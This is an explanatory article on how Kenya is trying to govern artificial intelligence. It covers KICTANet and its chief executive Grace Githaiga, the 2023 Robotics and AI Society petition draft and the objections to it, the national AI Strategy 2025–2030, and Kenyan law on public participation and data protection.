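# Grace Githaiga and KICTANet on Kenya's AI strategy and proposed AI laws

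## Grace Githaiga, KICTANet and how Kenya makes technology policy

Grace Githaiga is the chief executive of the Kenya ICT Action Network (KICTANet), a think tank and network for people and institutions concerned with technology policy in Kenya. ICT is short for information and communications technology. KICTANet comments on draft laws, trains people to take part in policy debates and runs a public mailing list where officials, engineers, lawyers and activists argue.

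There have been three attempts to govern artificial intelligence in Kenya since 2023. The Kenya Robotics and Artificial Intelligence Society Bill, 2023, reached the National Assembly by petition. The Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025–2030 is a government plan. The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026, is a Senate bill, and the Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy ("the ministry") has a draft AI policy alongside it. None of these documents is a law in force, and some could never become law.

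### Githaiga's career

Githaiga came to internet policy from community media and civil society. An undated profile by the German broadcaster DW, written while she was a doctoral candidate at the University of Nairobi, describes her as an associate at KICTANet. It also lists her as a former president of the African chapter of AMARC, the world association of community broadcasters, and a former director of EcoNews Africa. According to the digital rights group Paradigm Initiative, she later hosted *Take on Tech*, a weekly talk show on Kenya's public broadcaster.

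Githaiga's title varies between sources, mostly because they date from different years. KICTANet named her as convenor in 2016, and Paradigm Initiative still used that title in 2021. APC's *Kenya UPR joint stakeholder report 2024* (2024), a submission on human rights in Kenya, lists her as "Dr. Grace Githaiga, CEO". The business site Khusoko used the same title in May 2026.

### What KICTANet is

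Alice Munyua founded KICTANet and later chaired the global Internet Governance Forum in Nairobi in 2011, according to the International Institute of Communications' *Alice Munyua*.

Sources disagree on when KICTANet was founded. The Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network of civil society groups, dates KICTANet to 2003 and traces it to APC's own project on access to ICT in Africa. An early KICTANet document also gives 2003, and says the founders set up a trust in 2005. But KICTANet's *ICT development in Kenya; Strategic positioning to catalyse growth* (2007) gives October 2004. In an application to ICANN, the body that coordinates the internet's domain names, KICTANet (2016) described itself as a loose platform that had existed since 2007 and had registered as a trust only in 2016. The project probably started in 2003 and the network probably launched in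 October 2004, but the 2005 and 2016 dates for the trust contradict each other.

The early document also names the founding trustees, including Joseph Mucheru, who was then at TESPOK, the internet providers' association. By January 2016 he was cabinet secretary (minister) for ICT, and KICTANet was handing him a wish list for his first 100 days. Kenya's technology sector is small, and people move between the network and the state.

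KICTANet divides its work into policy advocacy, capacity building, research and stakeholder engagement. For policy advocacy, it brings interested parties together to discuss the alternatives and then follows a policy's progress. It builds capacity through training and events intended to draw in new voices. A working group does the research, and stakeholder engagement takes place in town hall meetings and on the mailing list.

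For its first decade the network was little more than that list. Members exchanged over 30,500 messages in more than 8,000 threads between 2007 and 2017, and the list had about 3,000 subscribers by 2016. Anyone interested in ICT policy may join, including public officials, whom KICTANet expects to answer to other members for their decisions. Members write in their own names. For example, Wasilwa (2025) signed as a board member of another organisation when he urged members to question whether a bill then under discussion was constitutional, and his view was not KICTANet's.

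KICTANet also convenes the Kenya Internet Governance Forum, the national offshoot of the United Nations Internet Governance Forum. It has met since 2008 and held its nineteenth edition in May 2026. Barrack Otieno, a longtime member of KICTANet's core team, told the 2026 meeting that attendance had grown from 60 to more than 300. Government, companies, engineers, academics and campaigners discuss internet policy there on an equal footing, an arrangement called the multistakeholder model. The forum makes no binding decisions. Kenya IGF's *Concept Note and Agenda* describes the format as "free from binding negotiations", and at the close of the 2026 meeting a ministry official promised only to pass the resolutions to the ministry for consideration. Nairobi will host the global forum from 14 to 18 December 2026.

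In 2016 KICTANet named Access Now, APC and Hivos, all non-profit organisations, as funders. It said that it had taken no government money, though the government had supported joint events. The Slovak development agency supported a roundtable in 2024, and the Gerda Henkel Foundation backed a study of election influencers, which Ngugi (2026) covered this month in *KICTANet Report Warns of Digital Governance Gaps*.

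The events have commercial and official backers too. When she opened the 2025 forum, Githaiga thanked the British government, the German development agency GIZ, Meta, the telecoms company Safaricom and the Communications Authority, which regulates the sector (Githaiga 2025, *Kenya IGF 2025*). CIO Africa's *Kenya's Internet Governance Forum Signals a Continent Ready to Lead* lists the ministry, Meta, TikTok, Huawei and the European Union among the supporters of the 2026 summit around the forum. So some of the companies that an AI law would regulate, and the ministry that would help to write it, have supported KICTANet's largest gatherings. Neither list gives amounts. Sponsoring a conference is not the same as paying for a position, but it is a reason to compare what KICTANet says about AI with what critics without such ties say.

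### How KICTANet arrives at a position

A good example of this routine is the Public Participation Bill, 2024, a draft law from the Attorney General's office on how public bodies should consult people.

On 21 October 2024, Victor (2024), in *Public Participation Bill, 2024*, passed on to the list the Attorney General's call for views, with links to the draft and a deadline of 30 October. Members could write to the Attorney General themselves or reply on the thread with proposals for KICTANet to compile and send in. KICTANet had a memorandum ready on the day of the deadline. KICTANet's *Submissions*, the page where it files such documents, describes the memorandum as a matrix of concerns and proposed amendments, matched to provisions of the bill.

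The middle step, choosing which of the members' comments go into the memorandum, is the least visible, and members of the list do not vote on it. KICTANet told ICANN in 2016 that its trustees take most decisions through the community platforms and some directly, by consensus among themselves, and that "most" of those direct decisions match the community's views. A memorandum is therefore the organisation's position, informed by the members who replied in time.

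KICTANet followed the same pattern with a communications bill in 2023. After it sent in its comments, Kivuva thanked the contributors in *Memorandum on The Draft Kenya Information and Communication Act Amendment Bill, 2023* and told them that the debate could continue. KICTANet also signs joint memoranda with other civil society groups, as it did on a 2024 bill about public demonstrations.

### Petitions, bills, policies and strategies

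Kenyan debates about "the AI law" often run together documents of very different force.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Whom it binds | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petition to Parliament | Any person | No one; Parliament must consider it but need not grant it | The route of the 2023 Robotics Bill |
| Bill | A member or committee of either house | No one until it becomes an Act | The AI Bill 2026 |
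| Act | Parliament, with the president's assent | Everyone within its scope; courts enforce it | None specific to AI |
| Regulations | A minister or agency, using powers in an Act | Everyone within their scope | Data protection regulations, where AI uses personal data |
| Policy | A ministry, normally with Cabinet approval | Guides government; puts no legal duties on private firms | The draft AI policy |
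| Strategy | A ministry | Guides government; puts no legal duties on private firms | The AI Strategy |

Article 119 of the Constitution gives every person the right to petition Parliament, and a petitioner may ask it to pass, change or repeal a law. Some petitioners attach a complete draft law, which can look exactly like a bill but has no legislative standing until a member or a committee introduces it. Kenyans also use "petition" for a constitutional case in the High Court, and KICTANet has used the word for an ordinary submission on a bill.

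The Data Protection Act shows how a bill becomes law and how long that can take. The ministry at the time published a first version in 2009, but nothing passed for ten years. The bill that became law had its first reading in the National Assembly on 4 July 2019, passed on 7 November, received the president's assent the next day and took effect on 25 November.

A rival bill in the Senate, the other house, fared worse. Githaiga, Mwanzia and Kapiyo (2021) describe its history in *Public Participation*. Senators introduced their own data protection bill in 2018 and, after months of stalemate, agreed with the cabinet secretary in May 2019 to work his proposals into it. By then he already had Cabinet approval for a separate bill, which went to the National Assembly and became the Act. Two years later the Senate's bill was still waiting for its committee stage.

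Policies go through a different process, with fewer checks. In June 2016 the government opened a draft National ICT Policy, prepared by working groups of outsiders and officials, to about a month of public comment. The draft then stalled. The Cabinet approved a policy on 30 December 2019, and the ministry announced it on Twitter the next day. Githaiga and her co-authors found that the text differed significantly from the 2016 draft and that nobody had asked the public to comment on the new version.

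By convention, policy comes first and the law follows from it. KICTANet relied on this convention when it opposed the Information Communication Technology Practitioners Bill, 2020, which would have required people who work in ICT to register and hold a licence. After consulting its list, the organisation gave thirteen grounds against the bill. The second, "No Policy Backing", was that the sponsors had shown neither why Kenya needed the law nor what problems it would solve. KICTANet also said that the bill appeared to be the work of a single person, and that compulsory registration would shut out the self-taught young people the industry depends on. The convention is a standard of good government, not a legal requirement, so a Kenyan Act is not void for lack of a prior policy.

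### What public participation requires

Public participation has legal force. Article 10 of the Constitution lists it among the national values that bind every state organ and public officer in making laws or policies, and Article 118 requires Parliament to facilitate public involvement in its business. A ministry drafting an AI policy and a Senate committee handling an AI bill must both give the public a chance to comment, but neither has to agree with the comments.

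The Constitution does not specify how long the public must have to comment. Githaiga, Mwanzia and Kapiyo recommended at least 21 days' notice, but the periods they recorded were often much shorter. In February 2018 a National Assembly committee gave people a week to comment on the bill that became the Computer Misuse and Cybercrimes Act, and received 13 memoranda. The taskforce on data protection first allowed five working days, then extended the period into October 2018. A month for the ICT policy was generous by comparison. The three researchers draw on documents and interviews and give specific dates, but they are not outsiders, because KICTANet took part in these processes. They name it as one of three organisations that stood out for reaching the wider public on data protection.

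Even proper consultation doesn't cover changes made to a bill afterwards. Members of the National Assembly significantly changed the cybercrimes bill on the floor of the house. The Bloggers Association of Kenya went to court, arguing among other things that 14 of the provisions added there had never been put to the public. In February 2020 the High Court found the whole Act constitutional, and the bloggers' side went to the Court of Appeal.

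Parliament has been slow to settle the rules on public participation. A 2019 bill had not passed when the three authors wrote. The Attorney General's draft followed in 2024, and by April 2025 another version was before the National Assembly, according to Open Institute's *Submission on the Public Participation Bill, 2025* (2025). Authorities must currently publish the views they receive and their responses, according to Techweez's *How Parliament Could Quietly Kill Public Participation* (2026), but a proposed amendment would make this optional. People who wanted to know what became of their comments would have to file a formal request. That would make it much harder for an organisation that mainly produces written submissions to tell whether anyone had read them.

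### The laws that already reach AI

Kenya has no AI statute in force. In May 2026, the government was still turning the AI Strategy into a national policy and an AI Act, according to Khusoko's account of the forum.

Kenya's Data Protection Act, 2019, already applies to AI systems that handle information about identifiable people, and an independent commissioner enforces it. Section 35 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision made by a machine alone if it has legal effects or affects them significantly. Exceptions cover contracts, consent and decisions that another law authorises. If a lending app turns someone down with no human involved and the section applies, the lender must tell the applicant in writing that the decision was automated, and the applicant can ask for a fresh decision that does not rest on the software alone. Githaiga and her colleagues report that companies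 and public bodies differed on two issues while the Act was being developed: automated processing and whether data must stay in Kenya.

The protection has obvious limits. A lender can have a clerk approve whatever the model recommends and then argue that the decision was not "solely" automated. A system that uses no personal data, such as one that forecasts crop yields badly, falls outside the Act however much harm it does. Other laws cover some of what the Act leaves out: the constitutional right to privacy, the Consumer Protection Act, 2012, and the cybercrimes Act, whose offences apply whether or not the offender used AI. None of them requires developers to test a model before releasing it.

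## The Kenya Robotics and Artificial Intelligence Society Bill, 2023

The first of the three attempts came from Fred Ondieki Sagwe, a teacher at Shimo La Tewa School and chief executive of the Robotics Society of Kenya, a non-profit that promotes robotics, computing and chess in schools. In September 2023 he began asking people to help bring a draft law before Parliament. In *Proposed Legislation for the Establishment of the Kenya Robotics and Artificial Intelligence*, Sagwe (2023) argued that AI could create jobs and businesses but also threatened privacy, security and civil rights. His example was Worldcoin, a project that scanned people's irises in exchange for cryptocurrency. He pointed to the European Union's AI Act, then close to approval, as a sign of where regulation was heading worldwide. He proposed a professional body, the Kenya Robotics and Artificial Intelligence Society ("the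 Society"), to regulate practitioners and promote their work.

Sagwe also wrote that his organisation had already introduced a bill in both houses. That was wrong, since only a member or a committee can introduce one, and in the same letter he asked for help getting the bill introduced.

The National Assembly received a petition asking it to enact the draft. According to the parliamentary record published by Mzalendo, a group that monitors Parliament, the Speaker summarised Sagwe's case and sent the petition to the Public Petitions Committee. The National Assembly of Kenya's *Petitions Tracker 2026* (2026) lists it as Petition No. 75 of 2023, presented on 30 November, with a committee report due by 29 February 2024. DataGuidance's *Kenya*, a legal news summary, dates the Speaker's announcement to 29 November.

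Sagwe's petition was one of several from occupations that wanted a professional body with legal powers. On the day the tracker gives for it, the Speaker also presented a petition for a Bankers Professional Bill. The House had received similar petitions for geophysicists and credit professionals in October.

### What the draft contained

People who argued about the draft were sometimes reading different texts. Reports from early 2024 describe a compulsory licence. According to DataGuidance, any person or entity in the business of robotics or AI would have to register with the Society, pay a fee and obtain a licence. Anyone who failed to register would face a fine of up to one million shillings (about $6,250), up to two years in prison, or both.

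TechCabal's *Kenya's AI and robotics bill proposes a $6,250 fine for unregistered entities* (2024) quotes the licensing clause, which would have let the Society grant a licence on whatever terms "the county executive committee member shall consider appropriate". A county executive committee member is a minister in one of Kenya's 47 county governments, so a national body would have issued licences on terms set by a county politician. The drafter probably copied the clause from an unrelated law.

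But Techpoint Africa's *Kenya's AI bill, reportedly proposing a 2-year jail term for unlicensed businesses* reported that the bill contained neither the fine nor the prison term, and neither appears in the text of the Robotics Society of Kenya's *Kenya Robotics and Artificial Intelligence Society Bill, 2023* (2023). That document is dated 4 September 2023 but refers to a cybercrime amendment bill of 2025, so someone revised it long after the petition was submitted. Under this later text, all Kenyans may join the Society for free, partners and sponsors pay fees, and nobody needs a licence to practise.

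Under the later text, the Society would consist of six office bearers: a national chairperson and vice-chairperson, a secretary, an organising secretary, a treasurer and an assistant treasurer. Each would have to be a Kenyan citizen with three years' management experience and a degree focused on AI and robotics, and could serve two three-year terms. One of the Society's functions is to appoint its officers, but no clause makes clear who would choose the first six.

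The Society would advise the minister, write national standards and inspect companies for compliance. It would enforce those standards together with the ICT Authority, the data protection commissioner, the Communications Authority and other agencies. Its money would come from Parliament, fees, donations, grants and loans.

The draft also provides for a national robotics and AI commission to develop and implement regulations, and for "independent national supervisory bodies for enforcement". It has no rule for which of these bodies would prevail if they disagreed. A company could have faced three new regulators with overlapping powers.

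The bill lists thirty objects. Some are ordinary aims for a regulator, such as enforcing standards. Others include universal basic income, data centres in every county, blockchain for public treasuries and a national AI strategy that gives priority to Swahili. Several closely match the Robotics Society of Kenya's existing projects: robotics clubs, chess clubs and a solar-powered computer lab in a shipping container. To that extent the draft reads as a funding proposal for that organisation's programme, even though the proposed Society would have been a separate entity.

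The bill comes closest to a modern AI law in a single clause that sorts AI systems by risk. It bans facial recognition in public spaces, social scoring (rating people by their behaviour) and systems that manipulate behaviour. Other high-risk systems would need risk assessments, human oversight, bias checks and proper records. Companies with moderate-risk systems would have to tell users that they were dealing with AI and why. Low-risk systems would face minimal rules. But the clause has no test for deciding which group a system belongs in and no penalty for breaking the bans. The bill's only offence concerns conflicts of interest at the Society's own meetings and carries up to seven years in prison.

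### How it would have affected a small team

Suppose two graduates build a phone app that identifies disease from a farmer's photo of a maize leaf and suggests a treatment. The app uses a model they adapted from free software. They have a few dozen testers and no income.

Under the version reported in early 2024, the two founders would probably have needed a licence before they released anything. The draft defines AI as the ability of machines to perform tasks "typically associated with human intelligence", such as learning and problem-solving, and recognising a leaf disease easily fits that definition. Because the duty to register covered both persons and entities, the founders and their company might each have needed to register. They would have faced the same maximum penalty for not registering as a large firm selling face recognition to the police.

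The farmer would have learned very little from the licence. A licensed team could still train its model on photographs from another continent, and the model could mistake one blight for another, leading the farmer to spray the wrong chemical. The Society might eventually have caught the problem through its standards, but it would have had to write them first.

Under the later text, the pair could join the Society for free or ignore it, but they would have difficulty finding out which rules applied. The app looks low-risk, but a family can lose its harvest to a wrong diagnosis, so someone could reasonably rate the risk moderate or even high. If it counted as moderate, the pair would have to put safeguards in place and tell farmers that software had made the diagnosis. Each county could also set its own criteria for registering the industry, so a team selling across Kenya might have to check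 47 sets of rules. Since the text sets no penalty for ignoring the risk rules, a careful team would bear costs that a careless one could avoid.

In its analysis *Kenya Robotics and Artificial Intelligence Society Bill* (2024), the law firm Clyde & Co mostly welcomed the bill but found the same weakness in the definitions. The firm called the definition of AI too broad and vague, and warned that it could make it unclear how the law applies.

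### The objections of February 2024

Mwanaspoti's *Why IT experts want State to reject the new robotics bill* (2024), a republished Business Daily story, describes a session on 6 February 2024 at which critics addressed MPs. Alex Gakuru, a lecturer at the Kenya School of Law, led a delegation from the American Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. He asked MPs to have the draft bill withdrawn and predicted a "national disaster" if it passed. He told them that it was not based on any policy, that it was open to a court challenge because it was poorly drafted, and that it created offices and taxes without dealing with AI itself. The critics also complained that nobody had consulted people working in the field.

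Elizabeth Mutua, a lecturer at Dedan Kimathi University of Technology, said the draft was unclear on the place of women in the field and did not provide for changes to university courses. She told the MPs that Kenya had no public datasets for building AI and that no Kenyan university offered a degree in it. If she was right about degrees, very few people in Kenya would have met the later text's qualifications for running the Society.

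These witnesses spoke to the committee on communication, information and innovation, while the petition was with the Public Petitions Committee. The communication committee's chair, John Kiarie, promised consultation and did not defend the draft. He said Kenya needed an "overarching law" that would reduce the risks of AI without stifling innovation.

KICTANet had already made Gakuru's complaint about the missing policy against the ICT practitioners bill of 2020, which would have required practitioners to hold licences. TechCabal noted how similar the two drafts were. Parliament passed the practitioners bill in June 2022, but President Uhuru Kenyatta refused to sign it after the industry complained. Opponents of Sagwe's draft had therefore recently seen Parliament pass a licensing scheme over the industry's objections, which gave them good reason to speak up while the draft was still a petition.

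### KICTANet's policy brief and the discussion on its list

Kapiyo (2024) shared the story on the KICTANet list the next morning, in *Why IT experts want State to reject the new robotics bill*. A member named Waudo replied that he had not heard of the bill and asked for a copy, although the list was for people who follow technology policy and the National Assembly had received the petition ten weeks earlier.

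KICTANet published its own policy brief on AI on 20 February 2024. Kivuva (2024), in *Crafting Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Destiny*, introduced it on the organisation's website. Mwendwa Kivuva handles knowledge management at KICTANet, and his post sets out a list of problems:

- AI systems are often biased, and it is hard to find out how they work or to hold anyone responsible for them.
- Kenya lacks people with the right skills, and its workforce is not ready for the change.
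- Advanced hardware and funding are out of reach for many developers.
- There are too few local datasets. For the crop app, this would mean too few pictures of Kenyan maize.
- Kenya has no clear policy and legal framework that can adapt as the technology changes, which leaves room for misuse.

KICTANet warned that if Kenya did nothing, it could miss out on growth and jobs, and unchecked AI could erode public trust and deepen inequality. The remedies in Kivuva's post are general. He describes countries with well-defined AI strategies and adaptive regulation as the leaders, wants safeguards against bias and a workforce prepared for AI, and calls for government, industry, universities, civil society and international partners to carry out the brief's recommendations together. The post does not propose a particular regulator or a licence, or mention Sagwe's draft.

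Ali Hussein, a list member who works in financial technology, called the brief "well balanced overall". He read it as cautious about any regulation but as arguing for a comprehensive national AI strategy. On that reading, KICTANet leaned towards the draft's critics. But it had also named the lack of a legal framework as a problem, so it was not arguing that Kenya should leave AI unregulated.

An unsigned passage on KICTANet's download page for the brief is harsher, describing the bill as "misinformed and full of gaps" and its penalties as premature. It looks like a visitor's comment, and nothing on the page shows that KICTANet wrote it.

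The draft came up on the list again on 2 July 2024, in a thread titled *Kill the Kenya Robotics And Artificial Intelligence Society Bill, 2023*. Kivuva (2024) clarified in the thread that no such bill was in Parliament, only a petition that Parliament had not yet considered. He told members that they could write to the Clerk of the National Assembly individually or as a group.

Kivuva was right about the draft's legal status, which mattered to anyone trying to stop it, because opponents of a petition need to persuade the committee considering it, while opponents of a bill have to follow it through readings and amendments. His claim that Parliament had not considered the petition was less well supported, because the tracker he linked to was nearly seven months old. Seven weeks after his correction, Clyde & Co still called the draft a bill, writing that "the Bill ushers in a new era" of governance.

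Another member, Wainaina, replied to Kivuva, offering to put some people, apparently the petitioners, in touch with KICTANet for "further engagement on the Petition". It is unclear whether they spoke, whether KICTANet ever sent Parliament a memorandum on the petition, or whether Githaiga spoke publicly about it. Kivuva's message was a factual correction, and it would be a mistake to count it as opposition by KICTANet.

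### Was it too early to regulate?

Ndolo and Ouma (2024) made the fullest version of the argument about timing in August 2024, in *Why AI and robotics sector needs smart regulations urgently*. They wrote that a regulator of this kind requires a mature industry, which Kenya did not have, and pointed out that the country ranked 101st in a 2023 index of governments' readiness for AI. In their view, Kenya's real constraints were poor infrastructure, scarce expertise and high costs, and premature regulation would draw attention away from them. They also accused the drafters of gatekeeping, because some clauses restricted who could practise or research AI. NACOSTI (2024), the government's science commission, republished the article the day after it appeared.

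Still, there is a case for licensing. A farmer cannot judge a diagnostic model before relying on it, and a professional body can set a minimum standard of competence and expel people who fall below it. Sagwe made a version of this case to the Public Petitions Committee, according to The Mount Kenya Times' *House Committee Considers Petition On The Proposed Enactment*. He said the young industry needed oversight to make sure it followed data protection law. MPs were suspicious. Marwa Kitayama, the member for Kuria East, said people very rarely ask to regulate themselves, and asked what harm AI had done in Kenya to prompt the request.

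Sagwe answered that his organisation was borrowing from the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. But the GDPR doesn't support a licence, because it puts duties on whoever handles personal data and doesn't require programmers to join a professional body. The EU's AI Act, which puts duties on companies according to how risky their systems are, doesn't require this either. Ndolo and Ouma were only partly right to complain that the draft copied the Global North, since the clauses they most disliked had no counterpart in either law.

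Licensing also works best where one trained person is responsible for the result, as a surgeon is. With AI, the harm often comes from the organisation that uses the system. If a lender buys a credit model and wrongly turns people down, licensing the engineer who built it does not help those people. The critics were right about this part of the draft, because it would have burdened every small team at the start while providing very little protection.

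The argument is much weaker against early safeguards for people's rights. Kenyans are exposed to AI systems built abroad even while the domestic industry is young, and a shortage of local experts makes those systems harder to check. Worldcoin was scanning irises in Kenya before Sagwe filed his petition. A ban on social scoring would not require the makers of a crop app to register with anyone. Ndolo and Ouma objected much less to having rules than to a single regulator controlling entry, and they wanted bias audits, clear documentation of how systems reach decisions, and remedies for consumers.

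However, the Worldcoin case does not prove that Kenya needed Sagwe's draft, because the Data Protection Act already covered biometric data such as iris scans. The more obvious gap was in enforcement. The bans in the later text went further than the Act, but the text had no penalties or definitions, so a court would have had little to apply.

### What became of the petition

The Public Petitions Committee tabled its report on 3 December 2025, 21 months after the deadline. The National Assembly of Kenya's tracker lists the petition as "Concluded" and notes that the report went to the petitioners, but does not record what the committee recommended. "Concluded" means only that the committee had finished its work. A petition can reach that status without Parliament enacting anything, or even a member agreeing to sponsor a bill.

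As of 20 August 2026, the tracker shows no notice of a motion or debate on the committee's report on Sagwe's petition. By contrast, the committee's report on an August 2023 petition to ban TikTok was tabled in September 2024, and the House debated and adopted it in February 2026. The newspaper Nation wrote that the draft had never won support from government, regulators, civil society or the private sector. The ministry had already published its own national AI strategy by the time the committee reported on Sagwe's petition.

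## The Kenya AI Strategy 2025–2030

The ministry began work on its own plan two months after MPs heard the objections to Sagwe's draft. Gichohi reported in *Kenya's Path to AI*, on KICTANet's website, that the ministry opened the drafting process with GIZ, the German development agency, on 8 April 2024. KICTANet had spoken well of national AI strategies that February, so it had reason to welcome this.

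Linda Gichohi was a legal fellow at KICTANet, and much of her report lists what she expected from the strategy. She expected developers to explain how their systems reach decisions, and people who suffered harm to have a way to seek redress. She also expected audits of compliance with data protection law and penalties for breaking it. She wrote this before the strategy had any text, so her list is a useful standard for judging the result.

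### Who wrote it

According to the ministry's *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025), the drafters studied other countries' strategies, interviewed officials, ran an online survey and held focus groups and town hall meetings. They also held three large workshops, where participants voted for the members of a smaller working group. The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, an international network, ran the project with money from the European Union and the German government.

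The working group had 24 members. Four came from GIZ, a foreign aid agency, three from the ministry, two from Safaricom and one from Microsoft, and most of the rest from research centres, law firms and technology companies. GIZ had more seats than the ministry responsible for the strategy, but the ministry held seven of the eight seats on the steering committee above the working group. The annex lists the members of the working group and steering committee, the technical experts and the town hall hosts, and KICTANet is not among them. It may still have contributed, because the annex also thanks unnamed people who gave interviews or joined focus groups.

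In BMZ Digital.Global's *Poised to be an AI powerhouse*, Melissa Omino, who directs a technology law centre at Strathmore University, said the participatory approach had grounded the strategy in "a holistic Kenyan perspective". She was the strategy's legal expert, so she was defending her own work. But in *A Review of Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030*, Muchiri (2025), who has no role listed in the annex, also counted public participation among the strategy's strengths.

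The public had far less time to comment on the draft itself. The ministry opened the consultation on 14 January 2025 and closed it on 19 January, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Information, Communications, and Technology opened consultation*. That is six days, including both end dates and a weekend. In 2021, Githaiga and her co-authors had recommended at least 21 days' notice. The earlier meetings are a partial excuse for the short consultation, but raising concerns about AI at a town hall is different from checking the wording of a plan.

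### What the government committed itself to

The ministry launched the final text on 27 March 2025, according to Bizcommunity's *Kenya launches national strategy for responsible AI development*. Its stated vision is for Kenya to lead the region in AI research, innovation and commercialisation. The plan has three pillars (digital infrastructure, data, and research and innovation), supported by work on governance, skills, investment and ethics.

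The most specific commitments are about industry. Within five years the government is to build three data centres suitable for AI and a national factory for AI chips. It also plans to give 500 startups access to computing, public data and development tools, and to train 1,000 potential investors. Early uses under consideration include a maternal health chatbot in local languages and a system that recommends fertiliser to farmers.

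On data, the ministry plans a national policy, a legal framework for sharing and common standards so that public bodies and companies can exchange data. Local "data labs" would give researchers and developers clean datasets, helping to ease the shortage KICTANet identified in its 2024 brief. But the ministry also wants stricter rules on keeping data in Kenya and controls on access to data collected from Kenyans. These aims conflict in practice, and the plan has no method for deciding between them. For example, a startup that rents cheap computing power abroad benefits from the sharing rules but is hurt by the residency rules. Inside Privacy's *Kenya's AI Strategy 2025–2030*, written for companies' legal teams, warned that large cloud providers in particular could face localisation requirements.

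The first step on governance is a national policy on AI and other emerging technologies. The ministry would then review existing laws on employment, intellectual property and cybercrime, and set safety standards backed by audits. The government also plans a national AI risk and safety institute. Meanwhile, it would use a "soft regulatory framework", a term that usually means guidelines and voluntary standards without penalties. It would also set up regulatory sandboxes, where firms can test new products for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. Parliament would get an AI bill only "as AI matures in Kenya".

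The strategy sets no date for that bill and no test of maturity. Ndolo and Ouma had argued the previous August that Kenya's AI industry was too young for a dedicated regulator, and the ministry's order of steps fits that view. Yet the strategy also calls Kenya's existing legal frameworks inadequate and warns that AI could develop faster than the government's ability to govern it, so the ministry knew about the gap when it chose to wait. A decent argument for waiting is that a regulator that has watched products in a sandbox should be able to help write a better law. In the meantime, people harmed by AI have only the older laws to rely on.

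The commitments on ethics, equity and inclusion come closest to protecting individuals. Public bodies would have to carry out an ethical impact assessment of their AI systems and follow new guidelines when buying them. Citizens would get a way to complain about AI, perhaps through the Ombudsman. The ministry would also define "AI rights", run a public awareness campaign about them and promote the inclusion of women and people with disabilities.

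Suppose a county uses software to decide which poor households receive cash payments. If the government carried out its plan, the county would have to assess the system's ethical impact, and a family that the software wrongly rejected could complain. If a private lender's software rejected the same family for a loan, the assessment would not apply, because it covers only the public sector. The family would probably have to rely on the Data Protection Act's limits on automated decisions. The plan calls the assessment mandatory, but even the county would be bound only if a regulation or directive required it.

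### KICTANet's call for comments

On 14 January, the day the draft came out, a member who signed as Mutheu sent the link and the deadline to the KICTANet list. The message is preserved in the reply by Ngumi (2025), *Invitation to Review the Draft Kenya AI Strategy 2025–2030*. KICTANet's own appeal, *Contribute to the Draft Kenya AI Strategy 2025*, followed on Friday 17 January, two days before the deadline. David Indeje, who handles communications, asked members to concentrate on the chapters on the strategy's foundations and planned actions. They could use the ministry's template or an online form, and KICTANet would compile and forward the answers.

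One reply copied out the draft's goals, projects and measures of progress in full. Its author suggested that each member choose an objective, propose new wording and justify it. The advice was sensible, but members had very little time to follow it.

KICTANet does not appear to have published a submission. It is therefore impossible to say what it asked for, or to trace its influence on the final text. The reply does make it possible to see what changed between January and March:

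| Subject | January draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcing safety standards | Conformity assessments and technical rules | Adds safety audits |
| Ethical framework | Define ethical principles | Define "AI rights" as well |
| Under-represented groups | No framework of their own | A framework covering gender, disability and other groups |
| Measuring inclusion | Count representative datasets and ethical uses of AI | Also count the share of women and people with disabilities in AI |

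KICTANet would probably have supported all four changes, but so would many others. United Disabled Persons of Kenya, for example, had hosted one of the strategy's town halls. In both versions, the plan is to start with soft rules and pass an Act later.

### The Statement of Principles workshop

KICTANet had a much more visible role nine days after the comment period closed, when the ministry held a meeting in Nairobi in partnership with it on 28 and 29 January 2025, with support from the British government. The first day was for reviewing a draft Kenya AI Statement of Principles, and the second was for discussing Kenya's place in African AI policy. Mujesia (2025), in *Shaping the Future of AI in Kenya*, put attendance at 100 or more, while Musumba, in *Kenya Sets Stage for AI Leadership with Landmark AI Convening*, put it above 120. Both were writing for KICTANet, and Musumba was its AI consultant.

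Ali Hussein, who chairs KICTANet's board of trustees, opened the meeting by calling for a framework suited to Kenya's social and economic conditions. Mary Kerema, the government's secretary for ICT and e-government, wanted AI models developed in Kenya and said the framework should address privacy, accountability and bias. Philip Thigo, the president's special envoy on technology, argued in his keynote that AI systems should reflect Kenya's languages and cultures. Senator Crystal Asige said the pace of AI was leaving some generations and communities behind, and that social media had already made many young people lonelier. Neither account of the meeting lists Githaiga as a speaker.

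Mujesia gives the draft statement's five headings:

- **Safe:** AI systems should work without harming individuals or communities.
- **Sustainable:** AI should serve long-term economic and environmental goals, in proportion to a clear purpose.
- **Secure:** Systems should withstand deliberate attacks.
- **Trustworthy:** Developers and users of AI should be open about it and accountable for it.
- **Inclusive:** All communities should have equal access to AI and be represented in it.

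Musumba lists only four, without sustainability. The core principles under the headings include human-centred design, fairness, transparency, security, international collaboration, environmental sustainability, cultural relevance and adaptive regulation. These are hard to disagree with, and the statement only calls on governments, companies and civil society to embrace them. Panellists raised more practical ideas in discussion. They proposed labels and watermarks to identify AI-generated content, and wanted openness about how AI reaches decisions in areas such as welfare and criminal justice.

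One aim of the workshop was to plan how to build the principles into the national strategy. The final strategy has eight guiding principles, and several are similar to the workshop's, including inclusion, transparency and environmental sustainability. But most governments' AI documents contain much the same list, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the workshop influenced the strategy. It is unclear whether the government adopted the statement.

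### Githaiga on inclusive and rights-based policy

Githaiga opened the Kenya Internet Governance Forum on 14 May 2025, seven weeks after the strategy's launch. She mentioned AI once in her speech, listing "creating an ecosystem for AI and emerging technologies" among the forum's subjects, and did not mention the strategy. Her general remarks on technology policy give an idea of how she would approach AI.

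Rights-based governance normally means rules that start from people's legal rights, such as privacy and equality, and give them remedies when AI infringes those rights. Githaiga put more weight on how policy is made. She said KICTANet's mission was a "rights-based" ICT sector achieved through the multistakeholder model, in which different groups "co-create policy frameworks that balance economic growth with human rights protections". She linked this to public participation, which she described as central to the values of the Kenyan constitution. She mainly meant by inclusive policy that the people affected should help write it. She also spoke of "championing home-grown solutions", which is close to the strategy's principle of putting local talent and resources first.

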